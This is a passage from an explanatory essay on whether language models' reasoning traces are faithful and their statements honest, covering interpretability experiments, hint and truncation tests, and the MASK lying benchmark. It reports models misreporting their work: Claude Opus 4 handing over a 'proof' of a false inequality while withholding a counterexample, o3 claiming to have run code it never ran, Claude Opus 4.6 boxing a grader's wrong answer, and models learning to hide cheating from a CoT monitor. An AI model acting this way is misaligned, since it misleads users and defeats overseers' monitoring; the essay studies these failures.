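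Feucht and colleagues tested their account by copying activity from one prompt into another. Copying activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". In tests of this kind, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answered ordinary questions correctly. In the other direction, activity from the question about August should make the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. Tests in this direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. The extra 100 may arise because the network doesn't need a hundreds digit for months.

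The transplants also showed that when the model gave the wrong month, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplanted activity still produced the correct sum, 30 in this case, in 63% of the tests.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the number on all the relevant circles at once. For example, four months after March is July, the seventh month, but setting the circles to 6 should make the model answer "June". These interventions generally worked, but only after the researchers made the signal ten times stronger than normal. Goodfire therefore calls its account compelling but incomplete.

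The researchers also tested the model by removing neurons, which did not require such exaggerated signals. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, that seemed to do most of the addition. Removing these cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that layer left it at 86%. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training of the same model sharpened the circles in this layer.

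Feucht and colleagues' study shows what a faithful explanation would have to match, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because they did not compare the mechanism with the model's own explanations. "August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14" would accurately describe part of the computation. Counting month by month from September to February would be an equally valid way to get the answer, but it would misdescribe how the model got it. Nobody has yet shown how the network turns 14 into February, so adding "14 − 12 = 2" to the explanation would go beyond the evidence.

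### How much detail a faithful account needs

No readable text could list every operation in a network, so *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as correct causal abstraction. A causal abstraction is a simplified account of what depends on what. It may leave out detail, but it must include the important causes and correctly describe how they lead to the result.

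By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation is partly right. The network did add the two numbers and combine 6 and 9 to find the last digit, but the explanation is wrong about the carry. Someone could accept it as evidence that the model calculated the sum, but could not use it to predict what happens when the last-digit calculation fails, because column addition would pass the error on to the tens.

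The same issue arises when researchers describe a model's computation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that Llama's "addition circuit" is several parallel computations, each ambiguous by itself. Calling it one circuit is accurate enough for some purposes and too coarse for others. A claim that a text is faithful therefore has to specify the level of detail at which the text matches the computation.

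A model can reach an answer by several routes at once, which makes it harder to say what counts as an important cause. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network used the fact that Dallas is in Texas to reach Austin, but it also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the route through Texas did influence the answer. An explanation that mentioned only this route would be true but incomplete. Almost every prompt they studied involved several routes, so very few explanations would be faithful if they had to mention all of them.

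Experiments can also be misleading when a model has more than one route to an answer. If it has memorised the answer and also calculates it, blocking the calculation may change nothing, even though the calculation normally contributes. Changing the numbers in the problem is more informative, because the calculation would then lead to a new answer and the memory to the old one. In a triangle problem from Claude Opus 4.6's training, the two routes already gave different results. The model calculated 24 but answered 48 because it had memorised that value.

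Models can also make silent corrections, in which they fix an error without saying so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 cm, then later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the correct perimeter, 30 cm. Using the written 16 would have given 33 cm. The text doesn't show where the 13 came from. The model may have calculated 13 from the start and written 16 by mistake, or it may have recalculated the length without writing that down.

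A model that ignores its own mistakes in this way is more accurate than one that repeats them, as Wang and colleagues found in their experiments. It would also be more faithful if it wrote that 16 was wrong and showed the new calculation. A careful reader can at least notice the jump from 16 to 13 without looking inside the network, but the backwards reasoning in the cosine problem leaves no such contradiction in the text.

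### Do proofs have to show how they were found?

A mathematician could object that nobody expects a proof to show how its result was found. Archimedes found the volume of a sphere by imagining thin slices balanced on a lever, but he also gave a geometric proof that doesn't use the lever. In *The Method*, he explained that the balancing argument helped him find results but did not prove them. George Pólya wrote in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) that mathematicians have to guess a theorem before they can prove it, although the finished proof looks purely deductive.

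In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Imre Lakatos objected to this custom because it hides the struggle behind a theorem and makes its definitions look arbitrary. A tidy proof can still be valid, since his objection was to how mathematicians present and teach their subject. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku did nothing unusual when it justified its answer of 95 by column addition.

The objection is right about proofs, because a proof justifies its conclusion if every step follows, however the author found it. But an answer to "How did you get that?" is presented as an account of how the result was found, which a proof normally isn't. People also use a model's reasoning for purposes that proofs don't serve.

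One of these is predicting how the model will behave. The written steps for the cosine and the square root look much alike, but only the square root calculation stayed the same when the suggested answer changed. A reader who took both at face value would expect the model to resist a wrong suggestion in both problems.

Faithfulness also matters when a model checks an answer. Suppose a student gets 4 for the cosine problem and asks the model to confirm it. The model's agreement would seem to come from an independent calculation, but the model would only be repeating the student's answer with some steps added. A reader who can verify the cosine would find the mistake without knowing anything about the network, but any other reader has to rely on the model having done the calculation.

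Barez and colleagues estimate how often researchers rely on traces in this way. They collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 217 papers, central claims depended on the trace reflecting the model's actual reasoning, and 31 of these papers used the trace to support claims about safety or readiness for deployment. These figures are rough because they depend on a model's classification of excerpts. They still recommend traces for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to test whether traces are faithful before treating them as explanations.

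Auditors who read only the text may also have less evidence about newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

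## Testing faithfulness without opening the model

Most people who read a trace can't inspect the network that produced it, but they can change the prompt or the trace and see how this affects the answer.

### Five tests on one solution

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reproduce a short solution that makes a convenient example. The problem asks for the area of the region defined by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved it in four steps:

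1. Move all terms to one side: x² + 8x + y² − 2y − 8 = 0.
2. Complete the squares: (x + 4)² + (y − 1)² = 25.
3. Read off the radius of the circle, which is 5.
4. Calculate the area, which is 25π.

Every step follows and the answer is correct. The table shows how five common tests of faithfulness would work on this solution, with 36 as an invented wrong value.

| Test | Procedure | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
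|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | Ask for the area without any written steps | Writing something helped the model | The model can do without a trace, but may still use one when it has it |
| Early cut | Stop the model after step 2 and ask for the area | The later steps contributed | The model did not need the later steps |
| Inserted error | Change 25 to 36 in step 2 and let the model continue | An answer of 36π suggests that the model used the written number | The model ignored the number, or noticed the error and corrected it |
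| Removed step | Delete step 3 and let the model continue | The step mattered, or the gap confused the model | The step was unnecessary, or the model filled the gap internally |
| Planted hint | Add to the prompt that an expert got 36π | The hint probably influenced the model, and an honest account would mention it | The test gives no information about faithfulness |

The hint test checks whether the trace reveals something that influenced the answer, while the other four tests check whether the answer depends on the trace. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. In the cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku may well have used the 0.8 it had written, but it misrepresented where that number came from.

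Most of these tests go back to two papers from 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short, inserted errors and paraphrased the text. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, so the models were not relying on the exact wording. Smaller models were often more faithful than larger ones, and traces were less faithful on easier addition problems. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models in both papers are out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

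The results of editing a reasoning trace can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that explains why √144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer unchanged, because the model has other ways to get it. They also point out that an edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the strange text rather than the missing step.

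The no-trace test has a similar problem. A trace might help just because each extra token gives the network more computation, regardless of what the token is. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had failed before when they were allowed to write meaningless filler such as dots, particularly after special training.

### Hints that models do not mention

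Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer to every example question had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint in the prompt gave an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

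In 2026, another group ran the test on thirty models, using six types of hint. These included a remark by the user and grading code that seemed to have leaked into the prompt. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, so the results are not specific to mathematics. The group counted a trace as faithful if the model had switched to the hinted option and the trace both mentioned the hint and relied on it. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

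All thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points. The researchers identified several reasons for caution:

- A model that receives a right hint may mention it and also find a proper argument for the answer, which makes it unclear whether the trace relied on the hint. Counting mentions alone reduced the median gap to about 21 points.
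- A right hint counted only if the model had got the question wrong by itself, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second try. Leaving out every question that a model solved at least once in five attempts reduced the gap to 19 points.
- Most models had only a few dozen usable questions with a right hint.
- Many newer models show users only a summary of the trace, so the researchers had to judge the summary.
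- The researchers could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and its measured faithfulness depended heavily on which model judged the traces.

An automated system ran the experiments, and the researchers are about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. But the gap was in the same direction in every model and after each correction, so its existence is more credible than its exact size.

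The gap would make sense in mathematics too. A wrong answer has no valid derivation, so a model that takes one from a hint has to make an error or appeal to whoever suggested it. If the hinted answer is correct, the model may be able to write a flawless proof without mentioning the hint, so hints would be hardest to detect in the solutions that look best.

### Contradictions and shortcuts without a hint

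A hint test can only detect an influence that the experimenter has planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces in models' responses to ordinary questions. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, exactly one answer should be yes. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

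Such contradictions occurred at rates of up to 13% in models in commercial use, 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a trace. Arcuschin and colleagues present preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards "yes" or "no" and found arguments to fit that bias. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to justify an answer that is already fixed.

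Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to Putnam competition problems. In a workshop version of their paper, they describe models that used clearly illogical reasoning to simplify these problems. In the later version, they say that the models made speculative answers look rigorously proven, and that the errors could be subtle. Barez and colleagues add that the models sometimes reached the correct answer this way without acknowledging the logical leap.

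Suppose a problem asks for a formula that holds for every n. A model tries n = 1 to 5, guesses the pattern and then writes a general argument with a step that does not follow. That step makes the derivation invalid. The derivation is also unfaithful because it presents the formula as the result of the argument, when the model got it from five examples. If the model had written "the pattern suggests", the solution would still lack a proof, but it would be a faithful account of a guess.

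A reader can find such a shortcut by checking the mathematics, so it is easier to detect than a hidden hint. But an illogical step alone does not prove that the trace is unfaithful, since the model may have made an ordinary mistake and relied on it. The percentages for contradictory answers don't show how often models take shortcuts on Putnam problems, which are a very different task.

### A valid derivation with a hidden influence

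Liu and colleagues tried to measure unfaithfulness in solutions where the mathematics shows no sign of it. Their measure compares the earlier steps that a new step logically needs with the earlier steps that affect the model's predictions when it writes that step.

To find the logical connections, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, list the smallest set of earlier steps needed to derive each step. In the circle problem, each step needs only the one before it. They then calculated the solving model's probabilities for every token of a step when it was given the problem with all the earlier steps, with only the listed steps, and with none of them.

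D₁ is the difference between the first two sets of probabilities, and D₂ is the difference between the second and the third. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The unfaithfulness score is:

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The score is the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that the logical connections do not explain. Step 3 gives the radius and does not need step 1, but hiding step 1 still changed the model's predictions somewhat (D₁ = 3.77). Hiding step 2 as well changed them much more (D₂ = 25.0). The score for step 3 was therefore 3.77 / 28.77, or about 13%. The score for the whole solution was 4.7%.

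The researchers then added information to the prompt and told the model that it could use this information but must not reveal it. The circle problem gave these scores:

| Added information | Score for the final answer | Score for the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0% | 4.7% |
| An expert says the answer is 25π | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| An expert says the answer is definitely not 25π | 1.0% | 17.5% |
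| An outline of the four steps | 0.8% | 21.5% |

The model answered 25π every time, even when the prompt said this was wrong. All four derivations were valid and had the same logical structure, so a grader would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

Across many problems, the effects were smaller. Telling the model that its original answer was right raised the average final-answer score from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the cleaned version of Omni-MATH, but did not raise the average for the whole solution. Adding an outline raised the whole-solution average by only about one percentage point on each set. Telling the model its answer was right had a larger effect when it could lay out its MATH solutions freely instead of using numbered steps, raising the final-answer score from 9.2% to 18.5%.

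These experiments show that the measure responds to information the model was told to hide, but not how often models hide information without being told to. The score also captures a hint's influence only indirectly, because it compares different sets of written steps. If a model copies its answer from the prompt, the steps matter less and D₂ shrinks, so the ratio can rise even when D₁ is small. Some of D₁ may reflect wording, since an earlier step can change how a model phrases a later one without affecting the mathematics.

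The list of logical connections depends on a model's judgement too, but this seems to be a minor problem. When Liu and colleagues had two other models draw up the lists, agreement with the original averaged about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unfaithfulness scores were not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. They were higher when the model was less certain of its final answer, which suggests that a confident answer is more likely to depend on the steps that appear to support it. The study covered only small and medium-sized open models.

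### Steps that look important

A reader who trusts a trace also has to decide which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals this. They stopped a trace after each step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in this probability:

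importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that read like routine self-checks, but only the second affected its chance of reaching the final answer. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to about 94% because one coordinate had the wrong sign.

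Du and colleagues ran three small Qwen3 models on 180 problems, from grade-school questions to the AIME. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the same answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, with its long-trace "thinking" mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

The researchers then asked other models to identify these steps from the text. Without special training, even the best judge scored about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Training helped, but mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. When the trained models selected the 0.5% of steps that they rated most important, the results on new problems from the same sources were:

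| Traces | Selected steps that were consequential | Approximate best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 55–60% | 61% |
| Ending in a correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The better results for wrong answers may be partly an artefact. A wrong answer often seems to originate in the last line, so simply picking that line will often find the step that made the difference. For correct solutions, the text gave little indication of which step that was.

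A step can score low on this measure and still be relevant. Suppose a model can reliably work out whether "(true and false) or true" is true from any point in its reasoning. Writing that the bracket is false does not change its chance of success, so the step scores zero. The step is still logically necessary to that derivation, and the model may use it. Inserting an error would better test whether it does, because the model would then have to use either the written value or its own.

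The measure can also show when a hint has made the reasoning redundant. On 100 questions about who was at fault in a personal conflict, 58% of the smallest model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. A trace can therefore mention a hint and still contain reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

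Difficulty had the opposite effect. On AIME problems, nearly every response contained a consequential step, while responses to easier problems contained one less often.

### Answers that appear during the trace

Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode helped the smallest model mainly by giving it a better chance from the start. The share of responses that were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards was 24% with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

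That doesn't mean the model already has the answer, because in these tests it could write as many further steps as it liked after each cut. A student who can do long division will probably get the right answer to a division problem, but has not calculated it before starting.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did look inside the networks to find out when a model has an answer. They used small arithmetic problems, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. At each point in the text, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the values of A and B from the network's internal activity.

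Before Qwen2.5-7B started its trace, the best probe read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. The figure for A may be no better than guessing the most common digit, since five of the eight other models had an almost identical 17.8%. During the trace, the probes reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. All nine models showed this pattern.

Kudo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one problem into another. Once the model had written its trace, copying activity into the trace could change the final answer, but copying activity into the original problem did not. They conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the computation.

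The conclusion applies to problems with at most three calculations, single-digit values and a format that the model learned from examples in the prompt. A simple probe can also miss an answer that the network stores in a more complicated form. This is less of a concern because the experiments with copied activity show that the final answer depended on the trace.

This result is compatible with the hint tests. A hint gives the model an answer before it has done any work, and the trace can then become a justification for that answer. In the arithmetic problems, the model had no answer to copy, so it had to calculate one. Whether a trace is faithful therefore depends partly on what else the model could have used to get the answer.

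### Can a trace serve as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone does not explain what the model did. Among other things, they require each step to affect the answer and the answer to depend on the reasoning. A model that always admitted to using hints could still fail these requirements, because its other steps might not affect the answer.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objecting to treating the text as a record of thought at all. One piece of evidence, which Barez and colleagues also cite, is that models trained on random or corrupted traces can perform about as well as models trained on correct ones.

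The evaluation organisation METR, however, argues that traces remain informative even when they are not fully faithful. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the trace has to contain some of the work, and a monitor can read it. Du and colleagues summarise both as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it.

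Much of the disagreement arises because people need different things from a trace. A monitor looking for signs of cheating only needs the trace to reveal the plan somewhere, and doesn't need every step to describe the computation accurately. Someone who wants to know why a model chose one method over another needs much more from the trace.

Hint tests mostly use multiple-choice questions, where a model can adopt the suggested answer without solving the problem. They show that a convincing trace can omit the main cause of an answer, but not how often this happens when a model works through a hard problem without a hint. Training on corrupted traces shows that text can be useful without being meaningful, but not that models trained on meaningful text ignore its meaning. In the iGSM study, fully scrambled traces made accuracy collapse.

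The case for trusting traces is strongest on hard problems. Most responses in the AIME results contained steps that changed the outcome, but this supports only the claim that some part of the trace mattered. In correct solutions, neither judges nor trained models could reliably tell which part. In the iGSM study, many correct answers had invalid traces, so a model may also need to write something without needing to write a valid derivation.

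A monitor that reads a model's traces can lose its value if developers use it as a training signal. Barez and colleagues describe work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that traces revealed when models were cheating on their tasks. When the researchers penalised models for traces that a monitor flagged, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces and continued to cheat.

Models also need a trace for fewer problems as they get better at solving problems silently, which Anthropic has already observed in Claude Mythos 5.2. An AIME problem that one model can solve only in writing may be easy for its successor to solve without a trace. Anyone who trusts a trace because the problem is hard would have to repeat the no-trace test for each new model.

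## Honesty: whether the model asserts what it takes to be true

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an unfaithful account of how it added 36 and 59. Whether the account was also dishonest depends on whether the model took it to be true. A model can be dishonest about things other than its own reasoning, such as whether a theorem holds or whether it ran a program.

### Sincere assertion

Philosophers usually define sincerity by comparing what speakers say with what they believe. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams describes an assertion as an utterance by which a speaker either expresses a belief or intends the hearer to think that the speaker holds it. The assertion is sincere if the speaker holds that belief. Anthropic similarly describes an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its knowledge.

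Many sentences in a mathematical text are not assertions. A proof that √2 is irrational may begin "Suppose √2 = a/b", although its author does not believe this. Traces contain many such suppositions, as well as guesses that the model later drops. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, such as a persuasive essay that a user has requested. The clearest assertions are usually in the reply, where the model presents a number as the answer or a text as a proof.

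Assertions also express a degree of confidence, which mathematicians indicate with words such as "theorem" and "conjecture". Someone who has only checked a formula in a thousand cases but calls it a theorem claims too much, even if they are convinced it holds.

Williams pairs sincerity with a second virtue, accuracy, by which he means taking care to find out what is true. Careless people can still be sincere. A model that writes a false proof may likewise take every line to be true because it did not check the proof properly.

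### One false sentence, five explanations

The number 8,051 equals 83 · 97. Suppose a model tells a user that it is prime. To establish that by trial division, the model would have to try every prime up to 89, since the square root of 8,051 is about 89.7. The same false sentence could have any of these explanations:

| Failure | What led the model to write "8,051 is prime" |
|---|---|
| Lie | It found the factors 83 and 97, but the user wanted a prime |
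| Indifference to truth | It tested nothing and had no view, but a confident answer suited the conversation |
| Overclaiming | It tried the primes up to 50, thought 8,051 was probably prime, and wrote that it had proved this |
| Honest error | It tried every prime up to 89 but made a mistake when dividing by 83 |
| Confabulation | It misremembered 8,051 as a prime and sincerely described divisions that it had never done |

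*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher James Mahon in defining lying as making a statement one believes to be false with the intention that the receiver accept it as true.

In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt argues that liars have to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true.

Lying, indifference and overclaiming are dishonest, because the model asserts something it does not take to be true or claims more confidence than it has. Honest error and confabulation are not dishonest, though they can mislead the user just as badly.

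Confabulation was originally a medical term for when patients fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. Healthy people also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

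### Three stand-ins for belief

Nobody can tell these failures apart without knowing what the model took to be true. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they use stand-ins.

Ren and colleagues infer what a model believes from its answers to neutral questions. Each example in MASK concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separate prompts ask about it three times without pressure, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the model's belief; otherwise, it treats the model as having no belief about the fact.

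Another model then extracts the value asserted in each reply, and a program compares the values. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the tested model's belief, even if that belief was wrong. An evasive reply doesn't count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. The published lie rates range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and none of the models shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the questions are mostly about everyday facts.

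MASK measures only part of Mahon's definition. Its prompts are written so that a false reply could plausibly mislead someone, but it does not check whether the model intended to mislead, and it leaves out deception by omission. MASK also compares its automatic labels with hand labels for 150 examples, and the two matched 86.4% of the time.

Neutral questioning has a further weakness in mathematics. It shows what a model would answer if asked, but the model may not have worked out that answer when it wrote the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 would almost certainly give 60,671 if asked only for 27,903 + 32,768, so by MASK's standard the model's line "27,903 + 32,768 = 237" would be a lie. But the model may never have calculated the sum while writing that reply. Someone who writes "7 · 8 = 54" in a hurry would also answer 56 if asked, and few people would call the slip a lie.

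The trace is a better guide to what the model had worked out at the time. If it contains a refutation of a theorem that the reply claims to prove, the two plainly conflict. However, traces can omit what influenced an answer, and Ren and colleagues point out that some developers hide the traces. A trace may also include ideas that the model never accepted.

Internal states are the only one of the three sources of evidence that does not rely on the model's own words. Researchers can train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, or look for features they associate with deception. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two kinds of probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes that worked on plain statements often failed when the statements contained "not", so they had probably learned to detect something other than truth.

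Features can be just as hard to interpret, because a feature for deception can be active when the model is only reading about deception. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a request for help in disguising safety tests so that models would not recognise them. The model refused, and features for deception were active. They had already been active while it was reading the request, so Anthropic concluded that they reflected how the model represented the task.

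### The objection that models have no beliefs

Some philosophers and computer scientists think looking for a model's beliefs is a mistake. Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model only calculates which words are likely to come next, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" are misleading when applied to it. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models are not designed to convey truth, so their output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, whether or not it is accurate. If they are right, a model can't lie, because it has no belief to contradict.

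One reply is that beliefs are a matter of how a system behaves. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a belief if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing that belief to it. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that names Paris as the capital of France and also gives directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. They leave open whether this is belief in the human sense.

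Despite their doubts about probes, Levinstein and Herrmann also reply that training a model to predict text does not rule out beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. The feature Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 6 and 9 fits this argument because it also helps the model predict the year of a journal volume.

These replies are most convincing for simple facts and calculations, where one internal result guides many outputs. For an obscure theorem, a model may have no stable view and give a different verdict each time. Frankfurt's description would then fit a confident answer quite well. So the objection may hold for only some of a model's statements. Someone who dislikes the word "belief" can still ask whether a model's statements to the user agree with what guides its other answers.

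### A proof of a false inequality

The clearest mathematical case of a conflict between a trace and a reply comes from the training of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic describes in that model's system card. The model had to prove in Lean that the following holds for all real numbers x, y and z:

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

This is false. At x = y = z = −1, the left side is 6 · 3 = 18. The right side is −3 · (−3 + √9) = 0, so the inequality would require 18 ≤ 0.

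The inequality holds whenever x + y + z is not negative. In that case the square root is at least x + y + z, so the right side is at least 2(x + y + z)², which is never less than 6(xy + yz + zx). Whoever wrote the problem probably left out the condition that the numbers are positive.

Claude Opus 4 found the counterexample. It wrote in its trace that it should be honest with the user and include the counterexample in its reply, and that it was now "absolutely certain the theorem is false". It then considered using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but decided that the user didn't want that. It also considered adding a comment that the theorem seemed false, but wrote that the user might not like comments. The reply presented Lean code as a proof and did not mention the problem.

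The evidence about what the model believed is unusually good, because the model reached the same verdict several times after reconsidering it. Its intention is less clear. It also noted in the trace that the user would run the code and that Lean can't prove a false theorem, so it may not have expected the deception to last. Even so, the model was dishonest, whether or not it lied by Mahon's definition, because it answered a request for a proof with something it knew could not be one and withheld the counterexample that would have shown why.

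Anthropic had set the impossible task by accident and found the transcript while reviewing a sample of the training. It doesn't report how often this happened.

Claude Opus 4.6 faced a similar problem in training, with a statement that fails for n = 0 and n = 1. In its trace, the model considered that the problem might be a test of whether it would notice. This makes intent harder to judge, because a model that thinks the user already knows a statement is false may not expect to mislead anyone by "proving" it.

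### A prime number and code that never ran

In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), the evaluation organisation Transluce reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 made false claims about its own actions. A user asked the model for a random 512-bit prime, which is about 155 digits long. The model supplied a number and said it had checked it by running code, but it had no tool for running code. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake and said it could not recover the original prime because it had closed the program.

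Programs usually use the Miller–Rabin test to check whether a 155-digit number is prime. A composite number passes one round with a randomly chosen base at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 such rounds is less than one in a trillion. But each round takes hundreds of multiplications of numbers that long, which a model could hardly do reliably without running code.

Without the test, the model had little reason to think its number was prime, because only about one in 177 odd numbers near 2⁵¹² is prime. Presenting an untested number as a checked prime was therefore a large overclaim at best.

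The story about the code could be a lie, but Transluce suggests several other explanations. One is that OpenAI had trained the model to use a code tool, and the model continued to act as if it had one when the tool was missing. Another is that o3 could not see its traces from earlier turns of the conversation, so when the user asked how it had found the number, it had no record of its work and may have invented a plausible account.

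Confabulation is a reasonable description of that first account. It fits the later excuses less well, because the model added new details after the user challenged the claim. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run a calculation on its own laptop. Frankfurt's indifference to truth may be the best description of these replies, since they read like what a programmer would say in the same position and seem unaffected by what had happened. Showing that the model was lying would require evidence that it represented the claim about the code as false while making it.

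### Writing 48 after deriving 24

That kind of internal evidence exists for the triangle problem from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, where the answer key listed 48 instead of the correct 24. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour "answer thrashing" because its trace alternates between the two numbers.

The model wrote in its trace that it kept typing 48 by accident, that a demon had possessed it, and finally that it was going to type 48 in its reply. In the reply, it multiplied both sides of −½S = −12 by −2 to get S = 24, then gave the area as 48 cm² on the next line.

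This was arguably dishonest because the model had worked out the right answer, knew it was about to give a different one, and gave it without a warning. It may also have learned that 48 earned the reward, in which case it was giving the answer it expected the grader to reward.

The internal evidence points more towards a compulsion, because the feature for "48" was active before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at one point in the problem statement included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". On many transcripts of this kind, a feature associated with admitting slips, such as typing errors, was also active. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in this kind of episode, but also in many other long traces that showed no distress. Anthropic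 reports no deception features for the triangle problem.

However, "standard answer" can mean two things. The model may have remembered 48 as the true area, which would be a false belief that conflicted with the calculation. Or it may have remembered 48 as the answer that people accept for this problem, in which case it could have been deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. An activation oracle can also be wrong, so a single phrase from it isn't enough to decide between these readings.

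The three stand-ins for the model's belief give different results. The trace mostly supports 24, while the internal activity during reading supports 48. Neutral questioning might produce a mixture of both answers, which MASK would record as no belief. It may therefore be impossible to say whether the model took "the area is 48" to be false.

The model's confidence is easier to judge. It had just written many times that the answer was 24, so it was not sure of 48, yet it boxed 48 without qualification. The reply was dishonest because it expressed more confidence than the model had, although the model probably did not mean to deceive anyone, since it showed 24 on the line above. Even if the model could not avoid writing 48, it could have told the user that the two numbers conflicted.

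Claude Opus 4.6 once gave the right answer to a mathematical problem but seemed to lie about where the answer came from. The correct answer was 491. The tool the model had to use returned 492, but the model told the user that it had returned 491. Anthropic suspected deliberate misrepresentation because features related to deception were active.

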